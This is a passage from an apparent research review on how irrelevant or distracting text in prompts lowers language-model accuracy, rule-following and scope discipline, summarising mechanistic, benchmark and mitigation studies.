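Most people use instruction-tuned models, so the right-hand column better shows what one irrelevant sentence does in practice. The tuned models still lose between 12 and 24 points with false statements.

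Liu and Chu also looked for heads that matter across relations, keeping those selected by at least 8 of 16 single-relation searches. These made up 2 to 4% of each model's heads. Turning them off cut the entrainment of whole sentences from 2.0 to 1.1 per token. Average accuracy rose by 3.8 points when the distracting sentence was present and fell by 2.3 points when it was absent. Turning the heads off would therefore help a system only if distracting text were common enough to outweigh the loss on clean questions.

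### Larger models

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were less prone to copy words from false statements but more prone to copy random words. It measured entrainment in Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement raised the logit of the word it introduced by 9.7 in the smallest model but only 2.3 in the largest. A random word's logit rose by 0.8 in the smallest and 2.0 in the largest. One possible explanation is that larger models have learned more facts that conflict with a false statement, while a random word doesn't conflict with anything they have learned.

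Liu and Chu tested newer models with up to 72 billion parameters. They too found that larger models were less entrained by true, on-topic statements, but slightly more entrained by false ones. In their tests with opinion statements, larger models also gave a bigger boost to sentences that were on a similar topic but not in the prompt. An answer could therefore shift towards the subject of the background material without copying its words. Neither study included the strongest current models.

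### How irrelevant text weakens the right answer

Entrainment can make the right answer less probable just by making other words more probable. But irrelevant text also lowers the right answer's own logit, which competition from other words can't explain.

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, published in November 2026, Kukreja and colleagues examined this second effect with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Germany's capital city is Berlin" before the prompt raised the logit of "Berlin" by 4.8, and a sentence giving the capital of France raised it by 1.8. The false statement that Germany's capital is Munich lowered it by 2.6. "Computers are useful" lowered it by 1.1, although that sentence contains no alternative answer, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3.

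The researchers traced the information through five open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. These models alternate attention heads with feed-forward networks, which process each position in the text separately. At the word "Germany", the feed-forward networks add information associated with Germany. The irrelevant sentence leaves this information almost unchanged, so the model still has what it needs to answer. The same networks also add associated information at "Computers", although it isn't needed to answer the question.

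Copying heads then carry content from the irrelevant words to the last position of the prompt, where the model computes the next token. To confirm this, the researchers kept a head's attention weights fixed and replaced the information it read at one word with the information for a different word. The head's output shifted towards the replacement word.

Other heads, in the middle layers, mostly attend to text that could answer the question, such as the name of a city after "capital". About 1% of their attention went to unrelated text, compared with 19 to 27% for a statement of the right answer. Support for "Berlin" still fell, so low attention to the irrelevant sentence in these heads isn't enough to prevent the drop.

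To find heads linked to the loss, Kukreja and colleagues gave each head h an intrusion score:

s(h) = (1/N) × the sum, over N pairs of prompts, of a × max(0, c₀ − c₁)

Each pair consists of a question alone and the same question after irrelevant text. The symbol a stands for the share of the head's attention that goes from the last position to the irrelevant text. The head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit is c₀ without that text and c₁ with it. The score is the average, over all pairs, of a multiplied by the drop from c₀ to c₁. If a head gives 0.3 of its attention to the irrelevant text and its contribution falls from 0.8 to 0.5, that pair adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the sum. If its contribution rises, the pair adds nothing.

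A high score doesn't explain why support fell, so the researchers split each head's output into the part that came from the irrelevant text and the part that came from everything else. In Pythia-6.9B, a group of 20 high-scoring heads together contributed 0.66 logits less to the right answer after a short irrelevant sentence. The heads drew less support from the subject of the question, the words that state the relation, and the last position. The part from the irrelevant text accounted for none of the drop. In the running example, the heads add content related to computers and draw less support for "Berlin" from the question, but "Computers" doesn't directly reduce the support for "Berlin".

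The drop was much larger in GPT-2 XL, at 2.95 logits, and tiny in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.06. It can't come only from attention moving away from the question, because in Llama the irrelevant text gained 0.09 of these heads' attention, and 0.08 of that came from the marker that opens the text.

None of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B belonged to the published set of 36 entrainment heads for capital cities. This is about what chance would produce, since two random sets of these sizes would share less than one head on average. If both searches had found the same mechanism, most of the heads should have matched. The two sets also differ in location, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads in the last third of the model's layers, compared with three of the 36 entrainment heads.

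### Masking about ten heads

Kukreja and colleagues used the intrusion score to develop a remedy. They selected about ten high-scoring heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, excluding those that also help the model use relevant background. They then blocked the selected heads from attending to the background material when the model computed the next token.

The mask shifts the blocked share of each head's attention to the rest of the prompt. If a head had given 0.3 of its attention to the background, the mask multiplies the contributions from the remaining text by 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. The mask therefore removes copied content and also strengthens what the head takes from the question.

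The researchers tested the mask on four tasks and calculated how much of the lost accuracy it restored:

recovery = (accuracy with mask − accuracy with distractors) / (accuracy without distractors − accuracy with distractors)

On the arithmetic problems from Shi and colleagues' test, for example, Llama-3.1-8B was right 64% of the time without the irrelevant sentence and 47% with it. The mask raised accuracy to 59%, recovering 12 of the 17 percentage points lost, or 71%. For comparison, the researchers ran each question without the irrelevant sentence and copied the model's internal state at the last position from that run into the run with the sentence.

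| Task | Added material | Recovery with the mask | Recovery with a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | Irrelevant quantities in arithmetic problems | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | One irrelevant sentence in each problem | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | Irrelevant Wikipedia paragraphs | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | Irrelevant medical abstracts | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Mean | | 56.9% | 97.6% |

A recovery above 100% means the repaired model did better than it had without distractors. The repair shows that most of the damage is present in the model's state at one position and can be reversed there. It has no practical use, because it requires a clean run, which already provides a clean answer.

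The mask is less reliable than its average recovery suggests. For PubMedQA, the paper's appendix reports a recovery of 45% across the settings with results for every method, which would lower the overall mean to about 52%. The mask can also reduce accuracy: one extra abstract happened to raise Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the mask lowered it to 57%. A larger mask of 20 heads, including some that also help with relevant background, recovered only 30.5% on average.

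Someone also has to specify which text to block, since the mask doesn't distinguish useful background from distractors. When a prompt contained both, blocking both kinds of text for a group of 20 intrusion heads made the right answer less likely in three of the five models. In the meeting-notes example, someone would have to know in advance which paragraphs concern the budget, and a user who knew that could delete the others. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that offer their models only as an online service don't provide.

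The work on masking heads has so far used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most of it tested short factual completions. None of these experiments included a format, citation or scope rule. The same copying could plausibly bring the office move into a summary of the budget, but that inference extends results on short answers to long ones.

### Bans that name the forbidden word

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, January 2026) did test an explicit rule. Rana put 2,500 questions to the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each question had one natural one-word answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France. The prompt asked for a one-word answer but forbade the natural one by name. Rana collected 16 answers to each question, 40,000 in all. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, for which Rana reran every experiment after finding errors in the first.

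How often the model broke the ban depended on the word's prior probability, P₀, which is the probability that the model would have given that word without the ban. When P₀ was below 0.2, 5% of answers contained the forbidden word. The figure rose to 14%, 21% and 22% in the next three bands, and to 44% when P₀ was at least 0.8. Rana fitted this curve:

probability of a violation = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

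The curve gives a violation rate of 5% for a word the model would never have chosen and 45% for one it would always have chosen. It describes the average well, but questions with the same P₀ often had very different violation rates.

A ban on a word has to lower the word's probability more if the model was already likely to use it. If the model would have answered "Paris" 95% of the time, the ban must remove much of that probability before another answer becomes more likely. If the model would have answered "Paris" only 5% of the time, it would usually avoid the word without being told.

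The ban did help with likely words. Where P₀ was at least 0.8, it lowered the word's probability by 0.90 when the model's top answer obeyed the ban and by 0.19 when it didn't, for an overall average of about 0.56. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a word that remains the top answer must still be fairly likely. Where P₀ was below 0.2, the ban lowered the probability by 0.02 in 942 successes but raised it by 0.41 in 62 failures. These changes roughly cancel out, so naming an unlikely word brought no benefit on average.

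Mentioning a banned word explains only some of the failures. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In 40% of failures, it lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not enough to keep the word out of the output. In the remaining third of failures, it had little effect.

The model attended more to the forbidden word, such as "Paris", than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this pattern doesn't predict whether it will break the ban. Successes and failures diverged in the last six of the model's 28 layers. For likely words, the final feed-forward network added 12.4 to the forbidden word's logit in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention heads in the same layer subtracted only 0.8 and 1.2, respectively.

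Rana's test is harsher than most everyday bans on words, because the forbidden word was the expected answer and the model had to answer in one word. In a paragraph, a model can use a synonym or leave the point out. The questions were also easy, so the results don't show how well models obey prohibitions when the task is demanding. The results also come from a single model with 7 billion parameters.

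Rana suggests forbidding a category instead of a word, for example with "Do not mention any cities", but didn't test this. The rule against staff names in the meeting-notes example already does this. It keeps "Priya Nair" out of the instructions, but her name is still in the notes, where entrainment can make it more likely in the output. Deleting staff names from the notes first would prevent that. Where a violation would be serious, Rana recommends also filtering the finished answer, which works the same way no matter how likely the model was to use the word.

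## How the amount, kind and position of irrelevant text matter

Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy by making the input longer and by competing with the useful text. Accuracy tends to fall more when the irrelevant text resembles the question and when the task takes several steps. Some recent models lose almost no accuracy on average from unrelated text, but their answers to particular questions still change.

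### One sentence in an arithmetic problem

GSM-IC, a 2023 test, adds an irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems. Shi and colleagues used only problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve. Some of the added sentences shared the problem's topic, some named a person linked to the problem ("Jeanne's neighbour" instead of "Ada"), and some contained a number similar in size to the problem's own.

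OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 altered ones. It solved 63.1% of the altered problems when the added sentence was on topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. The names and numbers in the added sentence mattered less. Accuracy was 68.3% when the name came from the problem and 76.6% when it didn't. It was 70.2% when the number was similar in size to those in the problem and 74.6% when it wasn't.

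The sample contained about 40 versions of each original problem, and the model solved every version for only 6% of them.

A model given an irrelevant number can make an error that doesn't involve that number. In one problem, a bar of soap costs $8 and lasts Maria two months, so a year's supply costs $48. When the problem also included a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every ten months, the model answered $96. It multiplied $8 by 12, as if each bar lasted one month, and didn't use the ten. When instead prompted to split the problem into parts, the model did use the ten and answered $960.

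### More distractors and longer calculations

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced GSM-DC, a test that varies the number of distractors and the number of reasoning steps separately. A program builds a graph of quantities that depend on one another and picks a path to the answer. It then adds distractors, which are quantities that aren't on the path, and turns everything into sentences, for example about supermarkets on different campuses. Because the program has the correct path, it can check every equation in the model's working. A solution passes on "step accuracy" only if all its equations are right.

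The researchers tested six models on problems with two to five steps and 1 to 15 distractors. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Yang and colleagues summarise the pattern with a power law, in which E is the error rate, m the number of distractors and r the number of steps:

E(m, r) ∝ m^δ(r)

For Grok-3-Beta, the exponent δ was about 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step problems. Doubling the number of distractors would therefore multiply the error rate by about 1.08 (2^0.11) for two-step problems and 1.40 (2^0.49) for five-step problems. A 20% error rate would rise to about 22% and 28%, respectively.

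The formula is only a rough guide. With an exponent of 0.49, going from 1 to 15 distractors would multiply the error rate by 3.8. But Grok-3-Beta's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. Adding distractors clearly caused more errors, but the accuracy figures don't support using the published exponent to predict how many.

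Long calculations can also lose more accuracy because they have more steps that can go wrong. Suppose distractors lower the chance of getting each step right from 98% to 95%, however long the calculation is. The success rate then falls from 96% to 90% for two steps and from 90% to 77% for five. Having more steps would explain a larger loss in percentage points but not a larger exponent, because the error rate more than doubles in both cases.

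### Length without distraction

Adding distractors also lengthens the input. To separate the effect of length from the effect of distraction, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split each problem into evidence and a question and put padding between them. In one task, the evidence gives the values of 50 variables and the question asks for the sum of three. In a separate run, they also asked the models to recite the evidence and question word for word, to check whether the models could still find the information.

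With essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. On the sums, its accuracy fell 59 points from 96% within the first 7,000 tokens, while perfect recitation fell by only 8 points. Du and colleagues report accuracy losses of 13.9% to 85% across the experiments.

Replacing the essays with whitespace reduced the losses but didn't remove them. At 30,000 tokens, Llama still lost 48 points on the sums and Mistral-7B lost 30 on school arithmetic. The researchers then masked the padding, so that the models could attend only to the evidence and the question. This table gives the accuracy without padding and the points lost with 30,000 masked tokens:

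| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Points lost | Mistral-7B | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0% | 50.0 | 66.0% | 34.0 |
| School arithmetic | 86.1% | 19.6 | 64.5% | 15.1 |
| Multiple choice | 62.8% | 21.1 | 53.8% | 11.8 |
| Writing code | 57.3% | 50.0 | 34.8% | 7.9 |

A prompt with masked padding differs from the short prompt only in the distance between the evidence and the question. In another experiment, the researchers put whitespace before the evidence and kept the question right after it, so the distance was the same as in the short prompt but the models could attend to the whitespace. Llama lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17. "Length alone" therefore seems to cover two problems: a long gap between related pieces of text, and a large number of useless tokens.

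Larger commercial models mostly lost less. With 30,000 whitespace tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school arithmetic and none on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on school arithmetic. A Claude Sonnet model lost 67.6 points on multiple choice, but its results are hard to interpret because the paper lists identical figures for it on two other tasks. The strongest evidence that length itself hurts performance comes from two small open models.

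### A small share of hard distractors

Gao and colleagues did the reverse in May 2026, keeping the length fixed and changing the mix of distractors. One passage contained the answer, and the rest of the input, up to 128,000 tokens in all, was a mixture of hard distractors and either filler or random passages. Accuracy fell steeply over the first 10% of hard distractors and then levelled off. They measured this with a ratio:

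drop ratio = (accuracy with 0% hard − accuracy with 10% hard) / (accuracy with 0% hard − accuracy with 100% hard)

For Qwen2.5-7B on one set of questions, the first tenth of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss. They would have caused 10% if every hard distractor did equal damage. The researchers attribute this to attention. In the heads that locate the answer in Llama-3.1-8B, a token from a hard distractor received about 340 times as much attention as a filler token, so the first hard distractors received most of the attention that distractors could take.

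Each passage had 100 to 150 tokens, so an input of 128,000 tokens held about 1,000 passages, and the first tenth amounted to roughly 100 hard distractors. The result therefore doesn't show that one or two misleading paragraphs in a set of meeting notes would cause most of the possible damage.

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, used fewer distractors and newer models. They took 270 questions about long PDF documents and added two or four other documents to the one with the answer. The hard distractors were real documents on the same topic, which a model and then a person checked for leaked answers. The random distractors were hard distractors from other questions, so the two groups had similar lengths. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

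| Model | No added documents | 2 random | 2 hard | 4 random | 4 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 70.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 72.2 | 71.1 | 71.1 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 72.6 | 73.3 | 70.7 | 68.2 |

Hard distractors lowered GPT-5 mini's score by three to four points more than random ones did, a difference that would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.016 with both sizes combined). The other two models show no consistent gap. Gemini did slightly better with four hard distractors than with four random ones, and Grok did slightly better with two hard distractors than with two random ones. Topic similarity seems to matter for some current models, but its effect here was only a few points.

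### Large drops and stable averages

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about how much irrelevant text matters. In January, Lee and colleagues reported performance drops of up to 80% on NoisyBench, a collection of 11 existing tests with added distractors. In July, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang reported in *The Illusion of Robustness* that the average accuracy of leading models barely changed.

The 80% figure comes from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest model that Lee and colleagues tested. Hard distractors lowered its overall score from 32.4 to 6.3, a drop of 80.6%. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which one very low result can sharply lower, and this model's score on a simulated retail task fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The losses are smaller but still large with an ordinary average of the same 11 scores. That average fell by 45% for this model, from 48.5 to 26.8, and by 29% for Gemini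 2.5 Pro, whose harmonic mean fell by 38%.

Zhang and colleagues placed 10,000 tokens of made-up words before standalone questions and collected 20 answers to each question with the added text and 20 without. Across four sets of questions, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

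Gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others, so Zhang and colleagues calculated a measure that ignores the direction of each change:

instability = (1/N) × the sum, over N questions, of |accuracy with added text − accuracy without it|

If a model's chance of answering one question correctly falls from 90% to 60% and its chance on another rises from 30% to 60%, the average doesn't change, but the instability is 30 points. The researchers used the answers without added text to estimate how much instability random variation alone would produce, and subtracted that amount. They also calculated the average loss among the worst-affected 10% of questions.

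On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, GPT-5.4's average score fell by 2.1 points, but its score on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 26.2. Its instability was 4.6 points. GPT-5.5's instability was 2.4 points, and its score on the worst-affected tenth fell by 10.0. The affected questions differed between models, with an average correlation of zero, so one model's failure on a question does not help predict another's.

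The studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| | Lee and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Added text | Random documents, unrelated chats, or synthetic hard distractors | Mainly made-up words |
| Tasks | Searching documents, reasoning, questions about bias and self-preservation, using tools | Standalone questions |
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and smaller ones | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gpt-oss-120b and others |

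Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, which makes their results easier to compare. The model's score fell by 2.9 points with random documents in Lee and colleagues' test, and by 2.1 points with made-up words in Zhang and colleagues' test. The drops are thus close when the model, questions and type of text are similar, although Zhang and colleagues used the lowest reasoning effort and got a lower starting score.

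Hard distractors lowered the same model's GPQA score by 5.0 points, and an unrelated chat history lowered it by 12.3. The larger drop suggests that topic isn't all that matters. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a history of other questions and answers made GPT-5.4 more unstable than random webpages or made-up words did, perhaps because such a history has the same form as the task.

Scores dropped most when a model had to find its answer in supplied documents or use tools. With hard distractors, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84% to 33% on one set of questions that require several documents, and from 74.8% to 25.2% on the retail task. On competition mathematics it fell only from 87.7% to 83.2%. A mathematics problem already contains everything the model needs, but to answer a question from documents, the model has to separate the evidence from the misleading text.

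How researchers make hard distractors may also explain some of the gap. Lee and colleagues had a language model write them from the test question, then removed any that might help answer it. That filter doesn't exclude text that makes a wrong answer look right. The real documents in Luo and colleagues' test did much less harm, so synthetic distractors may exaggerate the damage from ordinary search results. But Luo and colleagues also tested newer models, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the models.

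### Whether longer reasoning helps

Lee and colleagues also found that models wrote longer reasoning and made more errors as the distractor became more similar to the question. They concluded that extra reasoning often harms performance when distractors are present. But they didn't control the length of the reasoning in this analysis, so a confusing passage could have caused both the longer reasoning and the errors.

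Zhang and colleagues found that raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low sharply reduced both its instability and its losses on the worst-affected questions. Raising it from medium to high did not reduce those losses further. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step cut its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions from 19.7 to 6.4.

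Some reasoning therefore protects models against meaningless text. It might protect them less against hard distractors, because a model can reason about a plausible but irrelevant document but not about made-up words.

### Rules in long conversations

The results so far measure whether answers are correct. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether models still follow a rule after up to 50 turns of conversation. The 28 rules included "Respond in three sentences" and "Never use 'green' in a response". Half of the final requests made the rule hard to follow, for example by asking what colour grass is on a sunny day when the model had been told not to use "green".

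The irrelevant material was a series of earlier questions and answers. The researchers edited the answers so that they all followed the rule in some conversations and all broke it in others. This difference affected how often the models followed the rule more than the rule's position did. All four models, from the Gemma and Llama 3 families, followed the rule far more often when the earlier answers did. With rule-following earlier answers, the two smaller models did about as well even when the rule appeared nowhere in the conversation, so they were evidently copying the pattern in those answers.

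Robinette and colleagues tested the rule's position by comparing stating it only in the first message with stating it in every user message. Stating it every time, together with earlier answers that followed the rule, gave the best result for each model. But a rule stated in every message is both repeated and placed next to the final request. Stating it once, immediately before that request, would separate the effect of position from that of repetition.

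Another experiment shows how quickly some rules can lose their effect. All the prepared answers obeyed the rule except one, placed five turns before the final request. These are the shares of final answers from Gemma 2 27B that followed the rule:

| Length of conversation | Style rules | Bans and other security or alignment rules | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 turns | 83.9% | 65.3% | 73.9% |
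| 25 turns | 9.2% | 54.7% | 33.6% |
| 50 turns | 1.5% | 58.0% | 31.8% |

Compliance with style rules, such as using bullet points, fell almost to zero. Compliance with word bans fell much less, probably because many answers would not have contained the banned word anyway. The smaller Gemma 7B's overall compliance did not decline, staying between 55% and 58%.

Even the 50-turn conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens, which is short compared with the inputs in the document tests, so length alone is unlikely to explain the whole decline. These results may not apply when a user pastes in one long document and asks one question, because the model then has no earlier bad answers to imitate.

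Repeating the rule whenever a checker detected a violation took about 30 tokens each time and raised Gemma 2 27B's compliance at 50 turns from 31.8% to 76.4%. Replacing the conversation with a summary and restating the rule raised it to 79.3%. A change to the model that gives instructions their own share of attention reached 81.2%, but it lowered Gemma 7B's compliance from 57.5% to 38.9%.

Longer reminders can reduce compliance. One version explained the violation, supplied a corrected answer and restated the rule. At 10 turns, it lowered Gemma 7B's compliance with bans and other security or alignment rules from 60.7% to 44.0%. Robinette and colleagues attribute the drop to repeating the forbidden words. A short reminder carries less of that risk, but it must still name the forbidden word if the rule does.

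### Removing irrelevant text first

If length and competing text both cause errors, removing irrelevant text should help both by shortening the input and by reducing competition. Gao and colleagues tested this with two inputs of about 131,000 tokens. One began with 80% hard distractors, and they gradually removed those. The other began with 20% hard distractors, and they removed the random passages instead.

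Removing hard distractors raised accuracy by nearly the same amount as removing other distractors until about 47,000 tokens remained. Removing the hard ones worked better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up 3% of the remaining distractors, compared with 97% in the input that had lost other distractors instead. Most of the benefit of filtering therefore came from shortening the input, unless the filter removed almost all the hard distractors.

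This favours retrieving fewer, better-matched passages over collecting many and removing some later. However, a stricter search may miss the passage with the answer. Gao and colleagues' inputs always included that passage, so their results don't measure this risk.

Lee and colleagues found little improvement from three methods that use a language model to refine the prompt or organise the context. The methods removed only part of the irrelevant text and sometimes discarded information the task needed. Distractors can also mislead the model doing the filtering.

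Telling a model to ignore irrelevant text sometimes helps. Adding "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions" raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on GSM-IC from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers, without that instruction, raised it to 88.1% but used much more compute. On NoisyBench, a prompt designed for searching long inputs only raised Qwen3-4B's overall score with hard distractors from 24.6 to 25.0.

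### Restating the evidence

Du and colleagues split the work into two requests. The model first copies the relevant evidence, then answers the question in a new prompt that contains only the question and the copied text. With 26,250 tokens of essays as padding, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school arithmetic from 35.5% to 66.7%. Accuracy also rose without padding, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so not all of the gain came from shortening the input.

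GPT-4o, which was already less sensitive to length, gained up to 4 points on questions about a collection of documents. The method works only if the model copies the right evidence. Du and colleagues report that open models lost accuracy on the same kind of task because they failed at this step.

For the meeting notes, a user could first ask for every paragraph about the budget, with its number. A second request would contain only those paragraphs and the four rules, which would leave out the passages on parking and the office move and put the rules next to a short text. But if the first answer left out paragraph 52, the summary would lack the decision about laptops, and nothing in it would reveal the omission.

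### Training with distractors

Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on 30,000 GSM-DC problems. The model trained without distractors did well on clean problems but poorly on problems with irrelevant quantities. The table shows step accuracy after different kinds of training, separating problems of up to 15 steps, the longest in the training data, from longer ones:

| Distractors in training | Clean test, up to 15 steps | Distractors in test, up to 15 steps | Distractors in test, over 15 steps |
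|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% | 13.2% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% | 6.9% |
| Medium number | 69.4% | 65.8% | 7.2% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% | 18.6% |
| Mixture | 78.1% | 73.2% | 15.3% |

Training with many distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors of familiar length, without lowering accuracy on clean problems. Training with few distractors gave a smaller gain and made the model worse on clean problems and on longer problems. For the model trained with many distractors, adding a search that scored partial solutions raised accuracy on the longer problems from 18.6% to 24.2%.

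Lee and colleagues had less success when they trained models on example answers to a mixture of questions with and without distractors. This training lowered Qwen3-4B's overall score on tests with hard distractors from 24.6 to 16.7. They attribute the fall to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erodes abilities that the model already had. The two studies' tests also differed. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of problem as in training, while Lee and colleagues used 11 benchmarks that weren't in their training data.

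Reinforcement learning worked better. Rewarding Qwen3-4B for correct answers raised its score with hard distractors from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful part of the input raised it to 33.4. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B improved less, from 41.6 to 42.3 with the first reward and 44.4 with both. The second reward encourages a model to pick out relevant text before answering, much as Du and colleagues' two requests do, but it requires training data in which the useful text is labeled.

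## Why answers include material outside the requested scope

In the meeting-notes example, the bullet about the office move is true and cites the right paragraph, but the user asked only about the budget. To stay within that limit, a model has to leave out accurate material that resembles what the user wants. Tests published in 2026 show that models often fail to do this. The extra material can come from a model's training, from documents, from stored facts about the user, or from information that a business adds to the request.

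### Several valid explanations for one question

Kim and Kim published PerspectiveBench in October 2026. It has 1,024 questions based on physics, biology and history textbooks. To build it, they had a language model split the textbooks into single facts, grouped related facts, and had the model list every way in which one group could explain another. For example, Rome's military decay could explain its fall through foreign invasion, political collapse and economic collapse. A question about Rome's internal breakdown asks for the political and economic explanations, so an answer that also covers the invasions goes outside the requested scope. The average question has 5.24 valid explanations, of which 2.16 match the request.

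Kim and Kim use Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge which of these explanations an answer contains, then calculate precision and recall from its judgments. People agreed with 82.7% of 220 of these judgments. With GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge, precision was two to five points lower for three of the models.

Kim and Kim tested ten models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model answered once from its own knowledge and once with ideal documents, which contained only facts supporting the requested explanations. The table gives the results without and with those documents. "Supported claims" is the share of an answer's claims that those facts support.

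| Model | Precision | Recall | Supported claims | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.6% → 48.8% | 68.6% → 78.8% | 35.0% → 67.5% | 487 → 237 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.1% → 47.5% | 63.3% → 76.7% | 43.5% → 63.6% | 414 → 376 |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.9% → 47.0% | 68.0% → 77.9% | 40.3% → 51.4% | 276 → 236 |
| Gemma3-27B | 38.5% → 46.2% | 65.1% → 73.6% | 48.7% → 65.9% | 461 → 281 |

The documents mainly improved grounding. GPT-5's share of supported claims rose by 33 points and its precision by 9. More than half of the explanations in a typical answer were still unrequested, even though the documents didn't contain them.

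A model that ignored the restriction and gave every valid explanation would have a precision of 41.4%. Without documents, all four models in the table scored slightly below that, so overall they were no more selective. They did better on the simplest questions, where only about a third of the valid explanations match the request but GPT-5's precision was 44.4%.

The all-inclusive answer also has a higher harmonic mean of precision and recall than any model, at 57.6 against 56.1 for the best model, GPT-5 with ideal documents. This is weaker evidence about the models than it seems, because the hypothetical answer has no length limit and so has perfect recall, which raises its harmonic mean even though the user wanted a narrower answer. Precision is the better measure of whether a model respected the scope.

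Strict scoring doesn't seem to explain the low precision. Under strict scoring, an explanation counts only if the answer reproduces every link in it, so long explanations are hard to cover. Giving partial credit reduced the average drop in recall from one-step to three-step questions from 34.4 to 13.6 points for three models, but their precision stayed low.

Some questions may leave their scope unclear. When three annotators judged whether the unrequested explanations were valid and distinct from the requested ones, all three agreed on 72.8% of 180 sampled questions. Precision was not consistently higher on the questions where they agreed, so ambiguity alone doesn't account for the problem. But no experts have answered the questions under the same scoring, so we don't know what precision a careful person would reach.

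### Shorter answers are not more selective

With ideal documents, the ten models' answers were 29.5% shorter on average. Kim and Kim conclude that the models compressed several perspectives into fewer words instead of dropping the unrequested ones. Results for individual models support this. GPT-5's answers became 51% shorter and Claude Sonnet 4.5's only 9% shorter, but both gained about nine points in precision. Without documents, Qwen3-32B wrote just over half as much as GPT-5 and was about equally selective.

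The documents changed the content of the answers as well as their length, so this doesn't test length directly. A cleaner experiment would keep the documents fixed and vary only a word limit.

Prompts that ask for less remove extra material from answers to simple factual questions. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) labelled the text of 500 answers from ten models. The core answer made up about 42% of the text, additional helpful information 21%, irrelevant text 18% and explanations 11.5%. Much of the irrelevant text came from Llama 3 and Phi-3 models, so the 18% doesn't apply to models in general, and all of these models are now old.

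Adding "Only provide the minimal answer" to the prompt shortened the answers by about 60%. The shorter answers also overlapped more with the reference answers, although that measure favours brevity when the references are short. But the instruction removed useful material. When a user asked how many metres 29 cm is, Gemma-2-9B replied "0.29", with no unit or explanation. A minimal answer to a question with several valid explanations could also still give the wrong one.

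### Telling a model what to leave out

Kim and Kim also tried to improve selectivity with two additions to the prompt, both used with ideal documents. One was an example of an answer that kept to the requested perspective. The other was an explicit order to exclude information from other perspectives. The table shows precision:

| Model | Basic instruction | With an example | With an explicit exclusion |
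|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.8% | 49.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 43.1% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 47.0% | 40.7% | 45.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 46.2% | 42.8% | 45.4% |

Only GPT-5 benefited from the exclusion, and the example made the other three models worse. GPT-5's precision was lower at high reasoning effort (43.7%) than at low effort (48.5%).

Kim and Kim argue that the models can identify the requested perspective but can't suppress the others. The models may instead misjudge where the perspective ends. The questions only hint at it, because the instructions for writing them forbade naming the relationship directly. One biology question asked for the sequence of steps in a process, and the answer also described the purpose of the steps. A model could easily regard a step's purpose as part of explaining the sequence.

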